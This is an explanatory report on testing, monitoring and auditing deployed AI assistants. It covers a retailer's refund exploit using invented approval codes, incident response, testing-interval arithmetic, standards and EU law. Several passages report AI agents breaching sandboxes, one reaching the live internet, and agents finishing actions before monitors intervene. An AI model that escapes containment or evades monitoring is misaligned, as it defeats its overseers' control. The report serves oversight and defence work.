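| Uncertainty | Automated success rate 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.17% to 0.52% if attempts are independent |
| Not tested | Photographs and languages other than English |

The 0.3% is the failure rate for these attempts, not the rate customers will experience. If the program wrote its 4,000 conversations from a few templates, the interval should be wider. The report should also include the number of replies sampled for each prompt and how the attacks were chosen. Kaur recommends setting the decision rule before testing starts, so nobody can choose a convenient standard afterwards.

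The grading rule needs care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's ban on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on these prompts was therefore poor evidence of unsafe behaviour.

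A report that compares systems should give both of the judge's error rates for each system, because these rates can differ between systems even when overall accuracy is the same. In the same paper's example, a judge that is 80% accurate on two systems reports failure rates of 60% and 46%, although both systems actually fail on half of all attacks. Keeping the individual replies and grades lets others correct mistakes later.

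*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also calls for records that link each finding to its fix. At the retailer, the three successful attacks that raised no alert each need two entries, one for the flaw that allowed the refund and one for the detector that missed the attack.

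## Handling alerts and deciding when to test again

The Hugging Face break-in showed that an alert prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Deployment corrections* (2023) argues that AI developers need contingency plans for cases where their checks before release fall short. The retailer also needs a plan, which should state who may stop the assistant, who may restart it, and which events call for new tests.

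### One alert from start to finish

On a Monday morning, the retailer's engineers tell the assistant to honour approval codes that shop staff give to customers. At 9:10 on Tuesday, a detector flags a conversation in which the assistant refunded $180 for a four-month-old coffee machine because the customer typed "approval code 7731".

A reviewer compares the order and the refund with the policy and confirms the alert, because no employee issued the code. The reviewer then searches the past day's refunds and finds 24 with invented codes, worth $3,000 in total. The detector flagged only three of these refunds.

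The shift manager grades severity by how fast the harm is growing and whether anyone can undo it. Money is still going out and will be hard to recover, so the grade is high. A wrong delivery date in one reply would get a low grade, and staff could correct it that week.

Next, before anyone knows the cause, the manager contains the problem by having the refund tool send every request with an approval code to staff, then checks the tool's own log to make sure the payments have stopped. That check is also necessary when the model's supplier stops the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitor stops the conversation. A notice that OpenAI has registered a block also doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The company tells businesses to keep the records, review any changes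 already made, and not retry the blocked task automatically.

If the manager can't tell which requests are affected, it is safer to stop all refunds and restore them one type at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

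To find the cause, an engineer uses a copy of the system to replay the coffee-machine conversation 20 times with each version of the instructions. The assistant pays out 17 times with Monday's version and never with the earlier one. The product owner chooses to roll back, because the earlier instructions worked and engineers can restore them in minutes, while a repaired version would need testing first. Rolling back doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. A retailer that rents its model can return to an earlier model only while the supplier still offers it.

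The head of legal decides whom to notify and checks whether any legal deadline applies. In this case, the retailer tells its accounts department and apologises to honest customers whose refunds it delayed. The head of testing adds the conversation to the tests that every new version must pass, along with some genuine codes that the assistant should accept. The detector team receives the records of the 21 refunds that raised no alert.

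| Step | Who has authority | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Reviewer on duty | One hour |
| Grade severity | Shift manager | 15 minutes after confirmation |
| Contain | Shift manager, without asking anyone else | At once if severity is high |
| Find the cause | Engineer on call | Same day |
| Roll back or repair | Product owner | Same day |
| Notify | Head of legal | As the law or contracts require |
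| Add a test and close the case | Head of testing | One week |

The time limits are invented, but the division of authority matters. The shift manager can stop refunds alone, but only the product owner can restart them, because a mistaken restart loses money, while a mistaken pause delays some refunds. A team can respond quickly if it has prepared enough. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when an OpenAI model reached the live internet from a supposedly sealed environment in September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

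OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar steps for safety incidents, from triage to a search for the root cause, but makes a written retrospective optional. The retailer should require one for every high-severity case, since busy staff will otherwise skip it.

### The reviewers' workload

The retailer's two-stage fraud detector raises about 57 alerts a day, of which 17 are real. Reviewing all of them at 10 minutes each takes 9.5 hours a day, or 66.5 hours over a seven-day week. That is nearly two full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness.

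Suppose the retailer assigns one reviewer, who can review 36 alerts in the six hours a day set aside for them. The other 21 join a queue. After 30 days the queue holds 630 alerts, and a new one will wait more than two weeks if the reviewer takes them in order. If the reviewer instead picks 36 at random each day and drops the rest, about six of the 17 real alerts go unread.

Reviewers can read an alert and still miss a real problem, especially when most alerts are false. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Reviewing conversations is a different task, so these percentages may not carry over, but the pattern is a good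 reason to filter alerts before people see them.

Doctors also receive software alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and some of the ignored reminders were probably unhelpful, so the figure doesn't show how many real problems the clinicians missed.

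The detection rate that matters to the retailer is therefore a product of three shares:

real detection rate = share flagged × share read in time × share recognised.

The detectors flag 85% of attacks, and reviewers read 63% of those flagged and recognise 90% of those they read, so the retailer acts on 48% of all attacks. That is fewer than ten of the day's 20, although the detectors catch 17. Hiring a second reviewer would help much more than buying a better detector.

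The retailer can also take cheaper steps. It can merge alerts about the same account so that one reviewer reads them together, and put cases where money is about to leave an account at the front of the queue. If there are still too many alerts, it should raise the detector's threshold until reviewers can handle them in the hours available. This drops the least suspicious alerts instead of leaving a random selection unread.

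Automated investigation can also reduce the work of reviewing alerts. OpenAI's newer monitoring runs classifiers that need little computing power on every token its models produce, and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators before alerting a person. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier system for the company's coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, from tens of millions of sessions. That is about seven alerts a day, which would take a little over an hour to review at 10 minutes each. But many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, and a small number of alerts is not evidence that the system missed little. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and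 human-checked monitoring as an open question.

### Calendar dates, triggers and continuous measurement

The approval-code fault began with an edit to the instructions, so a test prompted by the edit could have caught it on Monday. Testing in response to a change is most efficient because it focuses effort on what has changed. It doesn't work when nobody knows about the change, such as when a supplier adjusts its servers or fraudsters learn a new trick.

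Continuous measurement can catch those changes because it doesn't depend on anyone announcing them. Besides monitoring real use, the retailer could run about 33 test conversations every day instead of 3,000 every 90 days. This cuts the mean delay in detecting a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations from 50 days to 30. The delay stays at about 300 days for a fault that occurs once in 10,000, because the total number of tests is the same. Small daily samples also don't work well for comparing versions.

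Scheduled testing is still useful as a backstop, partly because small changes add up. Ten successive edits that each lower the share of good replies by 0.3 percentage points lower it by three points in total, yet each edit could pass a 3,000-conversation test, in which chance alone typically moves the score by 0.4 points. At each scheduled round, the retailer should therefore compare the assistant with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. A result can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people later find better tools and techniques for using the model.

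The table gives one reasonable set of triggers for the retailer.

| Trigger | Tests |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full 3,000 conversations on old and new versions; replays of recent traffic; all saved attacks; a new check of the LLM judge's error rates |
| Changed instruction | Conversations on the affected topics with old and new instructions; a smaller random set on other topics; all saved attacks |
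| New tool or higher spending limit | Expert red-teaming on a copy; attempts to exceed every limit |
| New user group, such as customers in another country | New conversations based on that group's requests; the judge's error rates on them |
| Incident | The failed case and variations on it; planted cases for any detector that missed it |
| Drift alert | Extra labelled conversations on the affected topic; a full round only if errors have risen |

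The amount of testing has to be proportionate to the change. If a full round of tests costs $20,000 and engineers edit the instructions every week, running a full round for each edit would cost over $1 million a year, and engineers would start calling their edits too minor to test. The retailer can avoid arguments about which changes require testing by having software start the tests whenever an instruction file, model version or permission changes.

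Other organisations use similar triggers. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer mentions periodic red-teaming and says that further exercises "may" follow changes to infrastructure, application code or threats. Because staff are free to ignore such a trigger, it gives little protection.

### Release to a small share of users

Even a version that passes its tests should go to a few customers first, a practice engineers call a canary release. Suppose the retailer gives a new version to 1% of customers, chosen at random, who together have 2,000 conversations a day. Staff label all of these conversations and 2,000 from the old version.

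If the new version has doubled the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, staff will find about 20 failures a day in the new group and 10 in the old. Chance typically moves that gap of 10 by more than five, so one day isn't enough to be sure. After three days the counts will be about 60 and 30, and chance typically moves the gap by nine or ten. The retailer can then withdraw the new version after about 30 extra failures, compared with about 3,000 if every customer had received it.

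A small release is much less likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only a 45% chance of appearing in those 6,000. Some outcomes, such as the warehouse's inspection of returned goods, also arrive too late. The retailer might therefore move from 1% to 10%, then 50%, and spend longer at each stage when the change affects refunds.

Each customer should stay with one version, or the retailer won't know which version caused a repeat complaint. Fraudsters may open new accounts until they reach a version with a weakness, so a version given to 1% of customers can cause more than 1% of the losses. The retailer should decide beforehand which result will stop the release, as with a scheduled round.

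OpenAI now also widens access to its own models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model moves from sealed research environments to employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring at first, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

### Calculating the interval between rounds

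The retailer still has to choose an interval for its scheduled rounds. More frequent rounds cost more but catch faults sooner. Let C be the cost of one round, r the number of harmful changes per day, H the daily cost of an unnoticed harmful change, and T the number of days between rounds.

Testing costs C/T per day. If a harmful change appears at a random time and the next round finds it, it lasts T/2 days on average and costs HT/2. With r such changes per day, the average total is

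daily cost = C/T + rHT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/T² + rH/2 = 0, so T = √(2C/(rH)).

If a round of testing costs $20,000, a harmful change appears once every 60 days, and each change costs $3,000 a day, as the invented approval codes did, then rH is $50. The interval between rounds, T, is √800, or about 28 days.

If monitoring promptly catches 80% of harmful changes, only one in five is left for the scheduled tests, so r falls to one in 300 days and T rises to about 63 days. The table's last column leaves out the cost of monitoring and any harm done before monitoring catches a fault.

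| Days between rounds | Testing per day | Harm per day without monitoring | Total without monitoring | Total with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $1,429 | $350 | $1,779 | $1,499 |
| 28 | $714 | $700 | $1,414 | $854 |
| 63 | $317 | $1,575 | $1,892 | $632 |
| 90 | $222 | $2,250 | $2,472 | $672 |

The retailer's current 90-day interval is expensive without monitoring, but with monitoring it costs only about 6% more than the best interval. Total cost changes slowly near the minimum, so rough estimates of C, r and H are good enough.

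The table also shows that monitoring is worth at most $782 a day, because it lowers the best achievable total from $1,414 to $632 a day. If monitoring takes two days to catch each fault, those faults cost about $80 a day, which leaves a saving of roughly $700. Labelling 2,000 conversations takes staff 67 hours, so doing it every day would cost more than it saved unless they earned less than about $10 an hour. With these figures, the retailer should use cheap signals every day and save large labelled samples for releases and alarms.

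### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that harmful changes arrive at a steady rate, that each costs the same amount every day, and that the retailer fixes a fault as soon as a test finds it. The rate r should include only changes that both the trigger tests and the monitoring miss. If those are mostly subtle faults, their daily cost may differ from the average.

It also assumes that a round never misses a fault. If each round has only a chance d of catching it, the mean delay is T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

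T = √(C/(rH(1/d − 1/2))).

A 3,000-conversation round has a 26% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. At that detection rate and with no monitoring, T, the time between rounds, falls from 28 days to about 11. This holds only if a fault that rare still costs $3,000 a day and every round uses fresh conversations. Larger or better-targeted rounds may be cheaper than running a round of this size every 11 days.

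Because the formula uses the average loss, it can give an interval that is too long when the harm is irreversible. Suppose another kind of flaw, which also appears once every 60 days, could let an attacker copy the retailer's whole customer database, at a cost of $30 million. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 on each day the flaw exists, the expected cost is $30,000 a day, and the formula gives an interval of about nine days. At that interval, the retailer would have about a 2.7% chance every year of losing $30 million, which could bankrupt it.

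If the damage happens as soon as the flaw appears, as when an agent deletes the only copy of the order records, scheduled tests can't reduce it. The retailer also can't estimate r for a disaster that has never happened. For this kind of harm, the retailer should test before every release, limit what the assistant can do, and block dangerous actions automatically.

### The AI developers' rules for testing again

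Leading AI developers have also had to choose testing intervals, mostly for severe risks such as help with weapons. Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), one set finished three days late because staff wanted to improve it. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements to a model, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms). It explained that the three-month rule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

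This is also an objection to the interval formula, which does not account for how preparation time affects the quality of a round. If rounds every 28 days left the retailer's staff no time to write new conversations, d would fall and the extra rounds would be much less useful.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. The company will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main severe risks it has already analysed publicly. If it finds that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead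 depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

OpenAI ties its main reviews to releases. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of safety advisers examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that, under European rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further, arguing for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning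 run of a frontier model continues.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead called for a further risk assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This approach avoids needless tests, but someone has to judge whether a change is meaningful or material, possibly before running the tests that would show it.

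These intervals are longer than the retailer's 28 days, but the companies are managing a different kind of risk. A catastrophic misuse could happen on any day of a six-month cycle, so protection has to come mainly from reviews before release, safeguards and monitoring. The retailer can choose its interval by cost because its refund errors are frequent and it can afford most of them.

One of OpenAI's practices would suit the retailer without being scaled down. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for doing so. The retailer could write on each approval that it lapses if the assistant's refund limit rises above $500, the shop opens in another country, or more than 30% of conversations concern refunds.

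## Checking a testing protocol against AI standards and law

A customer, an insurer or a regulator may ask the retailer whether its testing protocol meets a recognised standard. Conformity assessment is the process of checking a system or protocol against stated requirements. These requirements come from different sources, and a company can meet those from one source and fail those from another. Management standards cover how a company organises its work on AI, testing standards cover how to design and document tests, and laws create duties that an authority can enforce.

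### Management standards and what a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, how and when to do it, and evaluate the results. It must also audit itself at planned intervals and have senior managers review the findings. An annex lists controls, including testing, monitoring in operation and event logging. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a sample size or an interval between tests.

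An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the retailer follows a sound procedure if its records show that staff ran every scheduled round on time, reported the results to managers and fixed the failures they found. But the standard doesn't require the auditor to calculate each round's chance of catching a fault, which is only 26% for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The retailer could also have held a valid certificate while its assistant was paying refunds for invented approval codes.

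A certificate is therefore evidence only about how an organization manages the activities named in the certificate's scope. If the retailer's model supplier has a certificate, that certificate doesn't cover the retailer's instructions or refund tool.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function covers documenting tests, evaluating systems regularly and monitoring their behaviour in production. The "manage" function covers planning for monitoring after deployment, including user feedback, incident response and change control. The framework is a good list of topics for a protocol, but practitioners told NIST in 2025, for NIST AI 800-4, that they still lacked trusted guidance on how to monitor deployed systems.

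### Testing standards and the unfinished red-teaming part

Testing standards are more specific about method. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. The tester first identifies a system's risks, then chooses tests to suit them. According to the final draft's introduction and contents list, the standard covers data-quality tests, model tests, test-case design and measures of test coverage. It also adapts templates for test records. Its definitions include concept drift, but none of its headings is about monitoring a system in use. The retailer could follow it closely when preparing the 3,000 conversations and still get little help with the 18 million that customers have between rounds.

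Other parts of the series are less advanced. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft of Part 3, covers the analysis of AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red-teaming, is meant to cover how to plan an exercise, choose objectives and routes of attack, report findings and fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle. ISO registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, still listed it as a work item in late August 2026.

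ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* would suit the retailer best, because it covers systems that take text prompts and generate text. Singapore proposed it, focusing on benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. A working group has prepared a draft, but Part 8 builds on Part 7, which is also unfinished. A vendor who offers red-teaming "to ISO/IEC 42119-7" should therefore say which draft it means, and the retailer should judge the exercise by its attackers, budget and grading rule rather than by the standard it cites.

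### ETSI's method for continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026; ETSI TS 104 008) is meant to connect legal and management requirements with measurements of a particular system. ETSI is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. In its announcement of the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

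Any organisation that manages the quality of an AI system at any stage of its life can use the method, but no law requires it. ETSI describes the method as one way to meet the intent of the EU's AI Act, and expects future European standards to require continuous assessment. The table compares the method with a traditional audit.

| Step | Traditional audit | ETSI's continuous method |
|---|---|---|
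| Requirements | Auditors identify them for each audit | The company keeps a standing list |
| Planning | Auditors set objectives and scope | The company also turns each requirement into a measurement that software can run |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents | Software collects logs, outputs and settings |
| Findings | Auditors often use judgement | Software compares each result with a limit |
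| Report | Auditors issue it at the end | The system's status changes as results arrive |
| Follow-up | Auditors check the corrections separately | The next round of measurements checks them |

The company first writes a document listing every requirement that applies to the system. Where requirements conflict, binding law takes priority, followed by European standards written to support it, then industry practice and company policy. The company then identifies the qualities at stake, such as privacy or accuracy, and the risks to each. For every risk it doesn't accept, it writes at least one requirement, a metric with a unit, and a measurement method.

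Suppose the retailer's policy says that the assistant should handle refunds responsibly, which no program can check. A measurable version would require that at most one refund in 500 breaks the refund policy, with staff checking a random sample every week. By the rule of three, the sample would need about 1,500 refunds without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit.

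ETSI also requires the company to choose and state how often it will evaluate each requirement, and to justify any pass mark by the system's use and setting. The specification's examples use daily or weekly evaluations. This partly answers the question from NIST's workshops about whether continuous monitoring has to be continuous.

Evidence from a system in use can include logs, user inputs and outputs, settings, incident reports and records of changes. The company must state how long it will keep the results, and each stored result must be traceable to the assessment that produced it. Measurements must be highly automated, which is difficult for refunds because the best evidence sometimes comes from a person opening a parcel. When a measuring tool contains AI, the company's account of uncertainty must cover that AI too. If the retailer uses an LLM judge instead of a person, the file should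 therefore include the judge's detection rate and false-positive rate.

If the results meet the limits, the company or an outside assessor can issue a conformity status, and if they don't, the status must change or lapse. An assessment has to run every time the company deploys a new model. It can also run on set dates, after a system update or in response to an event such as drift. The retailer should list changes to the assistant's instructions among its triggers, because an edit to them caused the approval-code fault without any new model.

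A company may assess itself, give the evidence to an outside assessor or seek certification. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as data arrive. The company remains liable for the integrity of the data, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

Automated checks are frequent and consistent, but they cover only what somebody has already specified. An auditor talking to the retailer's staff might ask why no test includes a photograph of a receipt, but a program that compares failure rates with limits will not detect that gap. In ETSI's process, interested parties review the measurement plan before the first assessment and again after significant changes. Missing tests are most likely to be found in that review, so it deserves more of the experts' time than the weekly reports do.

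### A leak rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%

ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company whose assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies for staff. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in the outputs or logs, and the requirement is that no readable personal data appears there. A scan checks for such data by combining a model that finds names with fixed patterns for email addresses and phone numbers. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which the scan detects personal data, and the limit is 0.5%. The engineers judged this an acceptable risk because the scanner's false alarms make a limit of zero impractical. In a report covering July 2025, the measured rate is 0.3% and the system's status is "conformant".

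The report doesn't give the number of outputs and log entries that the software scanned. If the software found three leaks in 1,000 items, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 0.9%, well over the 0.5% limit. If it found 30 in 10,000, the upper end is about 0.43%, which is under the limit. At a measured rate of 0.3%, the sample has to contain about 4,800 items before the whole interval falls below the limit.

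Small samples also make the status unreliable from one report to the next. Suppose the true leak rate is 0.4% and the software scans 1,000 items a week. The measured rate will exceed 0.5% by chance in about 21% of weeks, so a certificate tied to this number would lapse about 11 times a year even though the true rate was within the limit. If the true rate is 0.8%, the system will still pass in about 19% of weeks.

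ETSI's rules partly cover this. They require the company to identify sources of uncertainty and recommend that it quantify or otherwise document the variation, for example with a confidence interval. But the example report contains no such figure, and the specification leaves open whether the measured value or the end of the interval has to meet the limit. The retailer should record a pass only if the upper end of the interval meets the limit, a fail only if the lower end is above it, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. ETSI's category of partial compliance can't replace "not enough evidence", because a system tested on too small a sample could be fully compliant or far from it.

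The scanner's errors also affect the measured leak rate. If it detects only 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.5%. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of clean items, there may be no leaks.

The metric can also understate leaks in replies because it counts outputs and log entries together, and a system may write many log entries for each reply. Suppose the assistant leaks personal data in 3% of its replies and writes nine clean log entries alongside each one. In 1,000 replies and 9,000 log entries, the scanner finds 30 leaks, a rate of 0.3%. The sample is large enough for that rate to pass the stricter rule, even though 3% of replies contain personal data. The retailer should measure replies and logs separately.

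A percentage limit also permits more leaks as usage grows. At 200,000 conversations a day, a 0.5% limit would permit leaks in 1,000 of them. This kind of scan counts an exposed first name the same as a full address. The example report cites the AI Act and Europe's data protection law as its standards, but neither contains a 0.5% allowance for leaks. The status means that the system met a limit the company chose, which a regulator could reject.

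### A drift alarm and its repair

The specification's other example ends in a failure. An invented company forecasts the next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. Every day, software compares recent data with the training data using the population stability index. In the first week of August 2025, the index reaches 0.27 after three days in a row above its limit of 0.20. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the report of 7 August sets a deadline of 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how the software scales its inputs.

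This report is better than the one on leaks because it includes the fault, the correction and the date. But it omits whether the shop should keep ordering stock from the forecasts during the eight days before the deadline. A change of status protects the client only if a written rule connects it to an action, such as having staff approve large orders.

The repair is also hard to verify with the drift index. ETSI relies on the next round of measurements to show whether a correction worked, but retraining on recent data makes the training data resemble the current data, so the index will fall almost automatically, even if the new forecasts are no better. Forecast error is a more direct measure. The company forecasts one week ahead, so within a week it knows what customers bought and can calculate the error of the old and new models on the same products. The drift index is useful as an early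 warning, but the company should use the forecast error to decide whether the fault is closed.

### The EU's monitoring and incident duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit checks and the pricing of life insurance, and Annex I lists product laws covering goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A retailer's AI assistant that answers questions and pays refunds is in neither group. But if the retailer let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, that could count as assessing creditworthiness and make the system high-risk.

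Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the system's risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies with the Act. It must also include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Testing every 90 days, with nothing in between, would be a weak way to meet this duty. According to the Council of the EU, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have removed the single harmonised plan. That change would have left more of the design to each company.

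Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

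These deadlines start when the retailer becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to notice one. If the instalment assistant started rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin the day after a test round, the retailer might not notice for 90 days and could still report on time. Until the provider has told the authorities, Article 73 also restricts investigations that alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause. The retailer should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version before rolling back.

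A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the dates. The table follows Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models document them, set a copyright policy and summarise their training data | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Users must learn that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
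| Main requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Main requirements for high-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of new laws, gives 2 August 2026 as the date both articles began to apply to products under Section A of Annex I. But the delayed sections contain the rules on what counts as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. On the tracker's reading, the maker of an AI-controlled lift already has to monitor its product, while the main requirements for that product start two years later. A company in this position should get legal advice before assuming that all its duties have moved to 2028. For Annex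 III uses, those requirements start on 2 December 2027.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500. If the retailer launched its instalment assistant in 2027 and gave it a new model in 2028, somebody would have to decide whether that change was significant. The main evidence would be the version record that engineers also use to trace faults.

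For now, the duty that most clearly applies to the retailer's assistant is to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. This notice is easy to test for, but a change as small as an instruction to keep replies short could remove it, so the retailer should check for it after every change.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The retailer rents its model, and the model's developer has separate duties. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

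Developers who sign that chapter commit to evaluating a model before release, using methods that include red-teaming. They must also use independent evaluators at that stage, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or the tools available to the model. After release, they monitor how the model behaves and give outside evaluators access for research. The Code sets its own deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

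This combination of calendar dates, triggers and monitoring is close to what a good protocol for the retailer would contain. But the developer tests for risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and has no reason to test whether the retailer's assistant interprets a returns policy correctly. ETSI's method would let the retailer's software look up a supplier's conformity status automatically and include it in its own assessment. That works for the parts the supplier is responsible for, but the retailer still has to test the combined system.

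### Levels of assurance

A company that checks itself can satisfy any of these documents on paper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust self-checking, given its record in other industries. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information at the leading AI companies, verify the companies' claims about safety and security, and assess their practices against relevant standards.

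The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What it offers | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes; proposed as the baseline for leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
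| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | No |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels are useful because "audited" can mean very different things. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors work largely from information the company supplies. According to the paper, no audit available today can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. An audit limited to public products would have missed the break-ins of 2026. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one of them stopped being true. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review major changes and incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically.

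The paper conflicts with ETSI on who defines the metrics. ETSI has the audited company lead the choice of metrics and limits, which an outside assessor may then verify or formally accept. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves. In the leak example, an auditor who could only confirm that 0.3% is below the 0.5% limit would approve a system that leaked personal data in 3% of its replies. With the freedom to change the metric, the auditor could ask for the leak rate in replies alone.

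The paper is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce harm. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to want evidence from the pilots they recommend, but not to dismiss the argument.

### Embedded evaluators and state laws

In September 2026, after the year's incidents, AI companies began to promise more outside scrutiny. Mid-month, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this as the first partnership of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White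 House document containing a voluntary commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

An embedded evaluator could see things that a visitor testing a finished model can't. For example, an embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the ExploitGym test continue after the 27 June alert. The objection would have helped only if the evaluator had the right to take it to senior managers or the public. The terms on escalation and publication in an evaluator's contract therefore matter at least as much as the evaluator's access.

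California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in autumn 2026 that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another that creates a register of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Companies can use the register to find evaluators, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to hire them or specify what they must examine.

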